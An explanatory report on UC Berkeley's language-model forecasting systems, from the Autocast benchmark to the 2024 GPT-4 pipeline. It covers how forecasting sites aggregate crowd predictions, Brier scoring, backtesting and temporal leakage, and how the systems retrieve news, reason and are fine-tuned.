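# UC Berkeley's language-model forecasting systems and how they compare with human crowds

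## Forecasting questions, human crowds and how accuracy is scored

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built programs that forecast real-world events, from elections and wars to rocket launches and basketball games. Each program relies on a language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text and writes text in response to what it is given. The program finds news articles about an event, passes them to the model and gets back a forecast, usually a probability. The researchers compared these forecasts with those of people who answer the same questions on public forecasting websites. The best-known paper, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), reported that its system came close to the accuracy of those people's combined forecast. Other groups made stronger claims later that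 year. The value of such claims depends a good deal on how the websites combine people's forecasts and how the researchers score accuracy.

### Judgmental forecasting

Much professional forecasting is statistical. An analyst fits a model to a long series of past measurements, such as monthly unemployment or daily sales, and extends the series forward. This works well when data are plentiful and the future resembles the past. Neither condition holds for many events that governments and companies care about, such as the first launch of a particular rocket or one country's invasion of another.

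For such events people use judgmental forecasting: a person weighs news, history, rough calculations and general knowledge, and states a probability. The person may consult a statistical model, but the final number is a judgment. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) gave the main reason for automating this work. It depends on scarce human expertise, so people do it for only a small number of questions. Halawi and colleagues added that human forecasts are slow and mostly come with little or no explanation. The Berkeley programs all automate judgmental forecasting, which this report calls "forecasting" from here on.

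A forecasting question is about a future event and has written criteria and a date by which the answer must be settled, so that forecasters agree beforehand on what would count as being right. Halawi and colleagues print a typical one from the forecasting website Metaculus: "Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday, May 1st, 2023?" A background note explained that SpaceX had received a launch licence on April 14, that a frozen valve had stopped an attempt on April 17, and that Elon Musk had promised another try within days. The answer would be Yes if the rocket left the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern Time on April 30, whether or not it reached orbit.

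The question opened on April 17 and was due to close on April 30. While it was open, forecasters could enter a probability and change it as often as they liked. The first combined forecast on record was 72.5%. It fell to about 65% the next day and stood at 73.4% on April 20, when Starship lifted off and the question was resolved, or settled, as Yes. Metaculus likens its resolution criteria to a legal contract, and its administrators annul a question when events make the wording unworkable. Some questions ask for a number or a date, but the comparisons between Berkeley's systems and human forecasters rest mainly on yes/no questions like this one.

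### How a website turns many forecasts into one

The 72.5% was a crowd forecast, the single probability that a platform computes from many people's forecasts. Platforms do this in quite different ways.

Metaculus calculates its crowd forecast as a median weighted towards recent forecasts. It takes only each person's latest forecast, orders these from oldest to newest, and gives the forecast in position *n* a weight proportional to e^√n. The crowd forecast is the value with half the total weight on either side. With 100 forecasters, the ten newest forecasts carry about 43% of the weight. Halawi and colleagues give the same formula but apply it to one person's successive forecasts, which differs from Metaculus's own account. A median also resists outliers. Equally weighted forecasts of 80%, 60% and 20% have a median of 60% and a mean of 53%, and lowering the 20% forecast to 1% doesn't change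 the median. Metaculus excludes bots by default.

Good Judgment Open, another forecasting website, averages the most recent 40% of each person's forecasts, according to Halawi and colleagues. INFER, a smaller platform, starts with a plain average and later gives more weight to people with good track records.

Polymarket and Manifold are prediction markets, where people bet instead of stating probabilities. A "Yes" share pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who thinks the event is 80% likely can expect to profit by buying at 70 cents, and the purchase pushes the price up. A price of 70 cents therefore serves as a forecast of 70%. Polymarket, where traders use real money, displays the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. If these are 34 and 40 cents, the site shows 37%. When the gap exceeds ten cents, it shows the price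 of the last trade.

Manifold's *FAQ* describes a market in play money, which users cannot turn into cash. A program called an automated market maker takes the other side of every bet. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, in yes/no markets the program holds a pool of Yes and No shares and keeps a weighted geometric mean of the two quantities constant. With equal weights, this keeps their product constant. Suppose the pool holds 100 of each, so the price is 50%, and a user bets 50 on Yes. The program adds 50 shares of each kind to the pool, making 150 of each, then gives the user Yes shares until the product is back at 10,000. The user receives 83.3 Yes shares, leaving 66.7 in the pool. The price of Yes is the No shares' fraction of the pool, 150 out of 216.7, so this bet moves the forecast from 50% to 69%.

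In a thin market, one or two people can make up most of the crowd. Halawi and colleagues removed the worst cases by dropping Polymarket and Manifold questions that had drawn few forecasts or little trading. Their overall human score still combines five platforms with four or five different rules, some with thousands of bettors and others with a few dozen volunteers.

### Scoring a forecast

No single outcome can prove a forecast of 70% right or wrong. Over many questions, though, good forecasters put high probabilities on things that happen and low ones on things that do not, and a scoring rule turns that into a number. The usual rule here is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. With *f* for the forecast probability and *o* for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), the score on one question is

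(f − o)²

and a forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is the mark of having no information, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. The last crowd forecast on Starship, 73.4%, scored 0.07.

The square is there for a reason. Suppose an event really has probability *p* and a forecaster reports *f*. The expected score is

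p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is smallest, at zero, when f = p. So the best strategy is to report one's honest probability, and a rule with this property is called "strictly proper". Some plausible rules lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of awarding the probability that the forecaster gave to the correct outcome. On a 70% event, an honest forecaster would then expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points, while one who claimed certainty would expect 0.7, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

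Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, has a different flaw. The table shows the scores a forecaster can expect on events with a true 70% chance.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.300 | 30% |
| 51% | 0.246 | 70% |
| 70% | 0.210 | 70% |
| 90% | 0.250 | 70% |
| 99% | 0.294 | 70% |

Forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same accuracy score, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% has no accuracy-based reason to report 70% instead of either. Accuracy also counts a 5% chance and a 45% chance that a bank will fail as the same "no", though a regulator would treat the two banks very differently. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, accept accuracy as a sanity check on yes/no questions but never as the main measure. Halawi and colleagues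 report it alongside the Brier score so that readers can compare their system with earlier ones.

A weakness of the Brier score is that its expected value includes the term p(1 − p), which depends on the question and not on the forecaster. Even someone who gives the true probability can expect to score 0.25 on a coin toss and 0.0475 on an event with a 5% chance. A set full of near-certainties therefore makes everyone's average look better, and a score of 0.15 on one set may reflect more skill than 0.10 on another. Scores are comparable only on the same questions, and ideally on the same dates, since forecasting gets easier as the deadline nears. Paleka and colleagues show that the mix of questions also affects who wins. On a set of 50 coin tosses and 50 events with a 5% chance, a forecaster who calls every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses averages 0.125. One who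 gives every rare event 5% but scores 0.15 on the coin tosses averages about 0.10, and looks better.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. Researchers measure calibration by sorting forecasts into bins and comparing each bin's average forecast with its share of Yes outcomes. Decision-makers want calibrated forecasts, but a forecaster can be calibrated while knowing little about the individual events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question on whether each will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in a hundred wins. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster is less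 well calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners won rather than 10%, but is plainly more useful. The Brier score correctly gives the second forecaster the better (lower) score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

### Why crowds are hard to beat

The classic example of an accurate crowd dates from 1906, when the statistician Francis Galton collected guesses of an ox's weight at a fair and the median came out almost exactly right. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting*, from ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, retells the story as the origin of crowdsourced forecasting. People hold different pieces of information and make different mistakes, and when they pool their guesses many of the mistakes cancel.

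When forecasts are combined by a simple average, the crowd's Brier score equals its members' average score minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo forecast three events, all of which happen. On each event, one of them says 90%, another 70% and another 20%, and each person gives each forecast once. Each person's scores are therefore 0.01, 0.09 and 0.64, an average of about 0.25. Their average forecast is 60% every time, which scores 0.16. Two of the three beat the crowd on each event, but none of them beats it over all three. If all three had said 20% every time, averaging would have gained nothing, because it improves on the members' average score only when their forecasts differ.

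*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* (2023), by a Metaculus employee, used the site's own data to test whether a small group of the best forecasters would beat the full crowd. It covered 1,033 yes/no questions with at least 50 forecasters each, and combined the forecasts of the 5, 10 and up to 30 people with the best past records by the usual rule. These groups almost always did worse on average than the full crowd. Even removing the people with the poorest records made the crowd slightly worse. Part of the effect may arise because a crowd of hundreds updates constantly, while ten good forecasters may leave old forecasts unchanged. The author lists this among the limitations.

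Other evidence suggests that selecting forecasters helps. The political scientist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project competed in a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies funded in the early 2010s. Its researchers identified superforecasters, people whose track records put them among the most accurate, and let them work in teams. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that teams of ordinary forecasters beat the plain crowd by about 10%, prediction markets beat those teams, and superforecasters beat the project's own market by roughly 25 to 30%. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* gives the best small superforecaster teams a smaller lead, about 10%, over the combined forecast of everyone in the project, after an algorithm had weighted members by track record and pushed their joint forecast towards 0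 or 1. A large crowd beats nearly all of its members, but a selected team that works at it can beat the crowd. These results do not really conflict with the Metaculus analysis, because the people it selected by reputation score forecast casually and alone.

"Human-level" can therefore mean several things. Researchers have used at least five standards, here roughly from the least demanding to the most:

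1. The median member of the public. Researchers survey people without forecasting records and take the middle answer to each question. This is already a pooled forecast, and so better than most of the people in it.
2. An individual forecaster, usually a typical active user of a forecasting platform.
3. The crowd forecast of a platform, or a market's price.
4. The superforecaster median, the middle answer of a group of superforecasters.
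5. A team of professionals. Metaculus employs Pro Forecasters, who must have at least 75 resolved questions and a year's experience behind them, as well as top scores and a habit of explaining their reasoning.

Halawi and colleagues used the crowd forecast as their benchmark. It is a harder standard than an individual forecaster, but a system that matched it could still be less accurate than a team of superforecasters.

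### Backtests and live tests

The cleanest way to test a forecaster is to record its predictions about events that have not happened yet, then wait for the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues call this kind of live test the gold standard, but say it is impractical for quick work because the wait can last months or years. By then the model may be out of date.

Most researchers start with a backtest, which uses questions that are already settled. They pick a past date, give the system only news published by that date, and score its forecast against what happened next. They can score hundreds of questions this way in days. People cannot take such a test because they remember how things turned out, so researchers compare the system with the crowd forecasts that platforms saved at the time.

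The restriction has to cover the model's training data as well as the news it receives. Developers publish a knowledge cut-off for most models, which is the stated end date of the training data. The June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 has a stated cut-off of September 2021, so a researcher could ask it the Starship question with some confidence that it had not read about the launch. The November 2023 version has a cut-off of April 2023, the month of the liftoff, so it might forecast correctly from memory. Stated cut-offs are approximate, and news searches limited by date can still return later information. Researchers use the term temporal leakage for cases where information from after the forecast date reaches the system. It is the main reason to treat a good backtest as weaker evidence than a good live test.

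### The systems

The Berkeley work began in 2022 with Autocast, a collection of forecasting questions and dated news that Zou and colleagues used to test the language models of the time. Most of them were at UC Berkeley, with co-authors at MIT, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Oxford. Danny Halawi, Fred Zhang, Chen Yueh-Han and Jacob Steinhardt, all of UC Berkeley, built the 2024 Berkeley system. Steinhardt had also worked on Autocast. In August 2024 Elvis Hsieh, Preston Fu and Jonathan Chen, also of UC Berkeley, published *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting*. The next month the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, released the forecasting bot FiveThirtyNine with the paper *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, by Long Phan, Adam Khoja, Mantas Mazeika and Dan Hendrycks. That paper also lists UC Berkeley as an affiliation. Halawi and colleagues hoped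 that cheap, accurate forecasts would help institutions make better decisions, and Zou and colleagues had earlier argued that forecasts could also make machine learning safer.

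## The first Berkeley benchmark, Autocast

By mid-2022 a few researchers had tried language models on forecasting questions, and Zou and colleagues criticized these tests. One experimenter had given Metaculus questions to GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, without filtering them by date, so GPT-3's training data would have included some of the answers. ForecastQA, a 2021 dataset, used questions written by crowdworkers with no forecasting experience. Many made little sense ("In July 2019, will an article say there were no volunteers in 2016?"), and the human forecasts were made after the events. The Berkeley group built Autocast from questions that forecasters had answered in real time, paired with news sorted by date, and the models they tested on it did badly.

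### Questions and news, sorted by date

Zou and colleagues collected every question they could get from Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell (which Halawi and colleagues list as INFER). Of the 6,707 questions, 3,722 had resolved. Some were true/false, such as whether a Tesla would demonstrate full autonomy before the end of 2021. Others were multiple-choice, or asked for a number or a date, such as when the US-Canada border would reopen. Every question came with the history of its crowd forecast.

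Autocast's news articles came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They total more than 200 gigabytes and run from 2016 to mid-2022, each with its publication date, so a researcher can reconstruct what a forecaster could have read on a given day. One question, which opened on January 14, 2022, was whether North Korea would launch an intercontinental missile that year. An article of January 18 reported a test of shorter-range missiles, and one of March 14 reported preparations for an intercontinental test. A model forecasting on March 1 could search everything published up to that day, including the January article but not the March one. The question resolved Yes on March 23.

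T5, the Google language model behind most of the Autocast forecasters, was trained on text written before 2020, too early to include the answers to the test questions. Zou and colleagues used questions that closed or resolved before May 11, 2021 for training and later ones for testing. A random split would have given answers away, since a training question about President Biden's stimulus plan reveals who won the 2020 election. But splitting by date gave the two sets different mixes of topics. Social topics, which included Covid-19, made up 12.6% of the training questions and 28.2% of the test questions.

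The researchers also added a negated copy of every true/false question, with the opposite answer, so that a model could not score well by always answering No. The test set had 775 true/false, 176 multiple-choice and 341 numerical questions. About half of the true/false questions are negations, which leaves roughly 390 distinct ones. Each true/false accuracy figure therefore has a standard error of around two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

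### Four kinds of model

Zou and colleagues tested four kinds of model in several sizes, from 0.2 to 4.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All were much smaller than GPT-3, an existing model with 175 billion parameters.

The simplest system was UnifiedQA, a general question-answering model that had no news and no training on forecasting. The second, T5, also had no news, but it was fine-tuned (trained further) on Autocast's training questions.

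FiD Static added retrieval to T5, giving the model relevant news articles along with the question. For each day a question was open, a search program ranked that day's articles by the words they shared with the question. A second program re-ranked them, and the model received the ten best articles from the whole period, each cut to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). In this design, called Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), the first half of T5 processes the question with each article separately, and the second half, the decoder, uses all ten results to produce one answer. Comparing FiD Static with T5 shows how much the articles helped.

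FiD Temporal updated its forecast daily, as a person following a story would, using only the top article from each day. The trained FiD Static model converted each article into a list of numbers, and GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, processed these lists in date order to produce the forecasts. Its training target for each day was the average of the crowd's forecast that day and the final outcome. If the crowd forecast 60% on a Tuesday and the event later happened, the target for that day was 80%. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a crowd moves its forecast for good reasons when news arrives, and that training only on final outcomes leaves out those movements.

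### Results

The table shows results for the largest version of each model. For numerical questions, the score is the distance between the model's answer and the correct answer, as a percentage of the range the question allowed, so lower is better.

| Forecaster | Parameters (billions) | True/false accuracy | Multiple-choice accuracy | Numerical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 50.0% | 22.1% | 34.5 |
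| UnifiedQA | 2.8 | 54.9% | 25.1% | not trained |
| T5, fine-tuned | 2.8 | 60.0% | 26.8% | 21.9 |
| FiD Static | 2.8 | 65.4% | 35.8% | 19.9 |
| FiD Temporal | 4.3 | 62.9% | 36.9% | 19.5 |
| Human crowd | – | 92.4% | 81.0% | 8.5 |

Halawi and colleagues later cited the true/false result as 65.4% against 92.8% for the crowd. The crowd figure should be 92.4%, which Zou and colleagues report in both the preprint and the conference version of their paper.

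Size and retrieval helped mainly in combination. Zou and colleagues gave each model a combined score, which adds true/false and multiple-choice accuracy, subtracts numerical error, and divides by two. As T5 without news grew from 0.2 to 0.8 to 2.8 billion parameters, its score barely changed (32.4, 33.7, 32.5), while FiD Static's rose from 33.5 to 37.4 to 40.6. The ten retrieved articles barely improved the smallest model's combined score and made it worse on numerical questions. Averaged over all sizes, FiD Temporal scored 37.8 against T5's 32.9 and the crowd's 82.5, so retrieval closed about a tenth of the gap between T5 and the crowd, even though T5 comes close to human performance on standard reading-comprehension tests.

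T5 got 60% of true/false questions right without any news, which is a little odd. General knowledge may explain this, but so could the negated copies of the questions. If, for example, 60% of the original questions resolved No, a model could score 60% just by answering No to ordinary wording and Yes to negated wording. If T5 learned even part of this pattern, the news-reading models probably did too, and their margin over guessing overstates their skill.

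FiD Temporal, which learned from the crowd's daily forecasts, was much better calibrated than FiD Static but not clearly more accurate. Zou and colleagues put the calibration error of the largest FiD Static model at 40%, FiD Temporal's at 17% and the crowd's at 8%. They reported these figures in an appendix. The main results table used accuracy, which ignores confidence and so doesn't reflect the improvement.

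### Intervals for numerical answers

A single number is a poor forecast of a quantity such as next year's global Covid-19 cases because it doesn't show how far off it might be. Zou and colleagues wanted models to give confidence intervals, such as a range that should contain the true answer 80% of the time. Autocast had fewer than 1,000 numerical training questions, too few to teach this across quantities from single digits to billions. The group therefore built IntervalQA, a companion dataset of 32,200 training questions and 6,170 test questions taken from existing collections of trivia, school mathematics and general knowledge. The answers are fixed quantities that someone could look up, so none of the questions involves forecasting.

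The researchers fine-tuned small language models to give a best estimate and ten nested intervals, for confidence levels from 50% to 95%. If too few true answers in a batch fell inside the 80% intervals, training penalized every boundary on the wrong side of the answer, which widened the intervals. Otherwise, training penalized width, which narrowed them.

To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the test questions by the size of the true answer and cut them into *b* bins of equal number. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers in bin *i* that fall inside the intervals for confidence level *c*, the error at that level is

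√( (1/b) Σᵢ (pᵢ − c)² )

and the final figure is the average over the ten levels. The bins matter. Imagine 80% intervals that contain 95% of the small answers and 65% of the large ones. With equal numbers of each, they contain 80% overall and look perfect, but the formula gives an error of 15 percentage points.

Larger models did better. Between the smallest (22 million parameters) and the largest (304 million), calibration error fell from 19.1 to 13.5 and the typical interval shrank from about 2,070 units to 305. Calibration error rose slightly between the two middle sizes, however, and 13.5 points is still a large error. The experiment does not show whether calibration on known facts carries over to numbers nobody knows yet.

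### The prize competition and Autocast++

A contest followed, partly because its backers considered better forecasting a safety goal. The ML Safety Newsletter announced $625,000 in prizes, including $100,000 for a warm-up round ending in February 2023. The organisers' website (Autocast, 2022) gave the contest dates as September 14, 2022 to April 17, 2023. In *Source of funding*, forum user hrosspet (2022) quoted the organisers' statement that the Center for AI Safety was paying, and asked whether the money had come from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had just collapsed. Halawi and colleagues report that no entry came near human performance. Given the size of the prizes, the weak results of 2022 were probably not due only to a few under-tuned models.

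Better retrieval helped somewhat. *AutoCast++* (Yan, Seraj and colleagues, 2023) kept the FiD Static design and improved the news going into it. The system first fetched 50 articles by word matching. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer OpenAI model, then rated each article's relevance to the question from 0 to 4, several times over. The system multiplied the average rating by a recency score, which depended on how fast human forecasters' accuracy typically rose at the stage of a question's life when the article appeared. GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the ten articles with the highest combined scores, and the T5-based reader worked from the summaries.

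The largest version reached 67.9% on true/false questions and 44.1% on multiple-choice, against 65.4% and 35.8% for FiD Static. The true/false gain amounts to about 19 of the 775 test questions, half of which are negated copies of the others, and could be partly luck. The multiple-choice gain is more convincing. Size now mattered little, since the 0.2-billion-parameter version scored 66.7% and 43.8%. When Yan and colleagues added their changes one at a time to the smallest model, relevance ratings and summaries alone raised multiple-choice accuracy from 29.6% to 42.1%. Once the model had this cleaner news, an extra training signal from human forecasts added almost nothing. In a separate test on a model of the same size, increasing the number of articles from 30 to 100 lowered accuracy. FiD Static's shortfall therefore came in good part from having no way to discard irrelevant text.

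One example from Yan and colleagues raises doubt about whether all these scores measure forecasting. A question that opened in July 2019 asked how many Atlantic hurricanes would reach Category 4 or above by November 30. The improved retriever found a November 29 article reporting that the season was nearly over and had produced two Category 5 storms. The correct answer was two, so answering the question with that article was close to reading comprehension. Yan and colleagues also criticise the older method for picking early articles that "lack depth for a retrospective answer".

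Autocast's main figures for the crowd and the models come from just before each question closed, when the outcome was often nearly public. The crowd's 92.4% is the accuracy of its last forecast, and FiD Static could draw on articles published up to the close. On questions open for at least two months, the accuracy of both the crowd and the combined forecasts of the two largest FiD Temporal models rose steadily towards the resolution date. The 92.4% therefore does not measure how well people forecast months ahead, and it is not comparable with the 2024 paper's accuracy figures, which average over several dates per question. The late timing also makes the models' 65% less impressive, because much of the information they missed was probably already in the news archive.

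### Answers without reasoning

Every model in Autocast and Autocast++ went straight from the question and articles to an answer. Halawi and colleagues thought this was a mistake, because a hard prediction often needs more computation than a network does in one pass over its input. A model that first writes out arguments for and against can use that text as working notes, and researchers can read it to see where a bad forecast went wrong, which they couldn't do with Autocast's models. But models this small would probably have gained little from writing out their reasoning, so the problem was partly due to the models available to test.

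Researchers could not simply rerun the benchmark with a larger model, because Autocast's test questions had all resolved by mid-2022 and a model with training data from after mid-2021 might have seen the outcomes in training. Yan and colleagues therefore left newer models out of their comparison, except for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote the summaries but made no forecasts. Its summaries could still, in principle, have revealed outcomes from its training data. Zou and colleagues had planned for the problem by promising regular updates, and they expected the supply of questions to double within two years.

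In the comments on *Paper: Forecasting world events with neural nets*, a forum post announcing the work, a reader asked when AI would reach human level. A reply pointed to a Metaculus question about Autocast's question set, where the median forecast was 2026. By then the training data of any leading model covered the whole test period, so a high score would mostly have shown recall of past events. Halawi and colleagues already faced this problem by early 2024, as knowledge cut-offs moved past 2022, and had to collect new questions before they could test newer models.

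## How the 2024 Berkeley system makes a forecast

The 2024 Berkeley system replaced Autocast's single small network with a chain of calls to OpenAI's commercial language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cheapest of them, summarizes news articles. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 writes the search queries and later makes three forecasts, each with its reasoning. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned, makes three more. A simple formula combines the six probabilities into one.

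The example throughout is a Metaculus question from June 2023. Reddit, a discussion website, planned to charge outside developers for heavy use of its data interface, and thousands of its communities had closed to the public in protest. Metaculus asked whether Reddit would announce a change to the fees, or a delay, before July 1. The question opened on June 13 and resolved No. Halawi and colleagues published the fine-tuned model's complete response to it. The search queries and the other five probabilities below are made up.

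### The date of the forecast

In a backtest the system forecasts each question on up to five dates, called retrieval dates. If a question is due to stay open for *D* days, the *k*-th date comes

(D − 1)^(k/5)

days after the opening, for *k* from 1 to 5. If the Reddit question was due to close on July 1, *D* was 18, and the dates fell about 1.8, 3.1, 5.5, 9.6 and 17 days after the opening: June 14, 16, 18, 22 and 30. The published response is the one for June 14. The gaps grow because questions are often most active soon after they open, and because some official closing dates lie long after the answer is known. On a question with the average window of 70 days, three of the five forecasts come within the first two weeks.

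The program skips any date after the question resolves. For the Starship question the formula gives April 18, 19, 21, 24 and 29, but the rocket lifted off on April 20, so only two forecasts count. Spreading all five dates between opening and resolution would leak the answer, because a question about whether something will happen by a deadline resolves early only if it happens. A cluster of early dates on a question with a distant deadline would therefore suggest the answer is Yes.

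### Finding and condensing the news

GPT-4 writes the search queries from two prompts. With the first, it writes short queries directly from the forecasting question, aiming to find useful news. With the second, it writes sub-questions and bases its queries on them. Halawi and colleagues added the sub-questions because direct queries missed considerations that often matter. For an election, the direct prompt led to searches for polls, while the sub-questions also covered campaign finance, the economy and geopolitical events. For the Reddit question, direct queries might be "Reddit API pricing" and "Reddit API delay". A sub-question about whether the company could afford to back down might add "Reddit profitability".

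The program requests six search queries and adds the question itself as another. It is unclear whether six is the total or the number per prompt. The program sends each query to Google News and NewsCatcher, a commercial news search service, and takes the top ten English-language articles from each service. Even if six is the total, that allows up to 140 articles, counting duplicates. Halawi and colleagues had compared five news services on 24 open questions, using GPT-4 to rate the relevance of the articles each returned from the previous 24 hours. Google News scored 39 points in total and NewsCatcher 35, while the other three scored 30.5, 23.5 and 16.5. Totals this low mean the comparison rested on a few dozen articles at most.

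The search window begins on the day the question opens, so on June 14 the program could search only about two days of news about Reddit, although the company had announced its fees earlier. Older context comes from the question's background note and from what GPT-4 learned in training. The program also reads web pages linked in the note, but only those from an approved list of news sites that date their articles. It discards any page with no date or a date outside the allowed range. These checks can still let in later information, since a page can change after its publication date.

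GPT-3.5 then rates each article's relevance to the question from 1 (irrelevant) to 6 (most relevant), and the program discards everything rated 3 or lower. A page that shows only an error message or a paywall notice should get a 1. To save money, GPT-3.5 sees only the title and the first 250 words, about 330 tokens instead of an average of 1,088. Halawi and colleagues tested this shortcut on 169 articles from 15 questions, using GPT-4's ratings of the full texts as the standard. GPT-3.5 discarded 27% of the articles that GPT-4 considered relevant, and 35% of the articles it kept were irrelevant by GPT-4's standard, though the researchers describe the filter's performance as high. A cheaper method, comparing numerical representations of the article and the question, kept the same share of relevant articles but let through more irrelevant ones.

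Finally, the system instructs GPT-3.5 to summarize each remaining article in at most 100 words, keeping any detail relevant to the question. It gives the forecasting models the 15 most relevant summaries, in order of relevance. Yan and colleagues had used a similar method on Autocast, but they gave their summaries to a small T5 network that answered without explanation.

### Writing out the reasoning

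The forecasting prompt gives the question, its background, the resolution criteria, the current date, the closing date and the 15 summaries. The best version then sets out seven steps for the model:

1. Restate the question in more detail.
2. Give reasons why the answer might be No, and rate the strength of each.
3. Do the same for Yes.
4. Weigh the reasons together, thinking like a superforecaster.
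5. State a first probability.
6. Consider whether that probability is too confident or not confident enough, and whether something is missing, such as the base rate (how often events of this kind happen).
7. State the final probability.

Halawi and colleagues designed the steps to address mistakes they had seen when models forecast without news. The models misread questions, so the prompt begins by having the model restate the question. The models were also overconfident, so step 6 checks for that. The model rates the strength of its arguments because it can produce weak ones as easily as strong ones and might otherwise count them equally.

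The printed version of this prompt fills in "today's date" with a variable named after the question's opening date, while the general template uses the retrieval date. The retrieval date is the sensible choice for anyone rebuilding the system, because a model given the opening date will overestimate how much time is left.

The fine-tuned model gets the same information without the seven steps, but its response to the Reddit question still followed most of them. It left out the first probability and the confidence check. It restated the question and listed reasons for No: chief executive Steve Huffman's firm public stance, no sign of a rethink inside the company, and a memo in which Huffman predicted that the protest "will pass". Its reasons for Yes were a possible loss of users and developers, talks with individual organisations that might lead to wider changes, and bad publicity. It rated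 Huffman's stance a strong reason and most of the reasons for Yes moderate, then answered 20%. The crowd forecast that day was 40%, so the model scored 0.04 and the crowd 0.16.

In another response, the fine-tuned model reasoned less soundly about whether the film *Barbie* would take at least twice as much as *Oppenheimer* in its US opening weekend. The retrieved articles contained projections, but the model wrote that *Barbie* had already done so. At the confidence check, it accepted its high estimate because it rested on "concrete data", and answered 95%. The crowd gave 73%, and the answer was No. The check did not catch the mistake because the model was relying on its own earlier text, which stated a projection as fact.

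### Fine-tuning on forecasts that beat the crowd

The researchers had 5,516 yes/no questions after cleaning their data. They used 3,762 for training, 840 for choosing settings (the validation set) and 914 for the final test. The training and validation questions had resolved before June 1, 2023, and the test questions opened on or after that date.

To fine-tune a model to reason about forecasts, Halawi and colleagues had existing models write many forecasts of past questions and trained on the better ones. Models normally learn to reason from good examples written by people, but forecasters rarely write down their reasoning in detail. Training directly on outcomes, with 100% for events that happened and 0% for those that did not, may teach a model to sound certain about everything.

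For each question, the researchers retrieved two sets of articles by varying the search prompt, the number of queries and the number of articles per query. They combined each set with four reasoning prompts: the best one and three others drawn at random, with better-scoring prompts more likely to be chosen. They ran every combination through both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1, because Claude did better on some questions, which produced 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 candidate forecasts. The system doesn't use Claude for anything else.

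Then the researchers filtered the candidates. They kept a forecast only if it had a lower Brier score than the crowd's and was no more than 0.15 away from the crowd's probability. Finally, they replaced its probability with the average of the model's and the crowd's. The Starship question, which resolved in April 2023 with a crowd forecast of 72.5% on its first day, shows what this does:

| Candidate forecast | Better score than the crowd? | Within 15 points of the crowd? | Result |
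|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | Yes | Dropped |
| 80% | Yes | Yes | Kept, with a training target of 76.25% |
| 95% | Yes | No | Dropped |

The score filter selects forecasts after the outcome is known. If an event happened, any forecast above the crowd's scores better than the crowd's, and higher forecasts score better still, even a reckless 99%. A model trained on forecasts chosen by this filter alone would learn to be more extreme than the crowd on every question. The 0.15 limit removes the forecasts furthest from the crowd's, and averaging halves the remaining gap, so a training target is never more than 7.5 percentage points from the crowd forecast.

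The targets probably still lean somewhat towards extremes. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd says 80% on many questions, the candidates fall above and below 80% equally often, and the typical target is five points away. The event happens 80% of the time, and the target is then 85%; otherwise it is 75%. The average target is therefore 83%. If most candidates were more cautious than the crowd, the lean would be weaker or might reverse.

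Because the training target includes the crowd's own forecast, the fine-tuned model learns largely to reproduce what a crowd would have said, with a small correction toward the actual outcome. It does not receive the crowd forecast when it answers a new question, but part of its skill comes from thousands of human forecasts of earlier questions, so it is not independent of the crowd and may share some of its errors. The method also needs questions that a crowd has already forecast. Halawi and colleagues call the method self-supervised, which is true of the reasoning text but not of the probabilities, since these depend on outcomes and on people's forecasts. Autocast's FiD Temporal had a similar training target.

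Averaging also has a drawback, because the model trains on some explanations that were written to support a slightly different number from the one they end with. The explanation written to support 80% on Starship, for example, would now end at 76.25%.

The procedure produced 73,632 candidate responses, of which 13,253 (18%) passed the filters. For budget reasons, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on only the 6,000 most recent of these, going through them twice. They used the June 2023 version because OpenAI did not yet offer fine-tuning of the newer one.

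Halawi and colleagues write that they ran the procedure on every training question at every retrieval date, but that would have given something like 260,000 candidates, not 73,632. The smaller number is exactly 16 × 4,602, and 4,602 is the number of training and validation questions together, which suggests that they used one date per question and included the validation questions. If so, validation scores that involve the fine-tuned model are too good, because it had trained on some of the same questions. Test scores would be unaffected, because the test questions opened later.

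### Combining six forecasts

The November 2023 version of GPT-4 answers each question using the three best reasoning prompts. The fine-tuned model answers a single prompt three times at a temperature of 0.5, which adds some randomness so that its responses differ.

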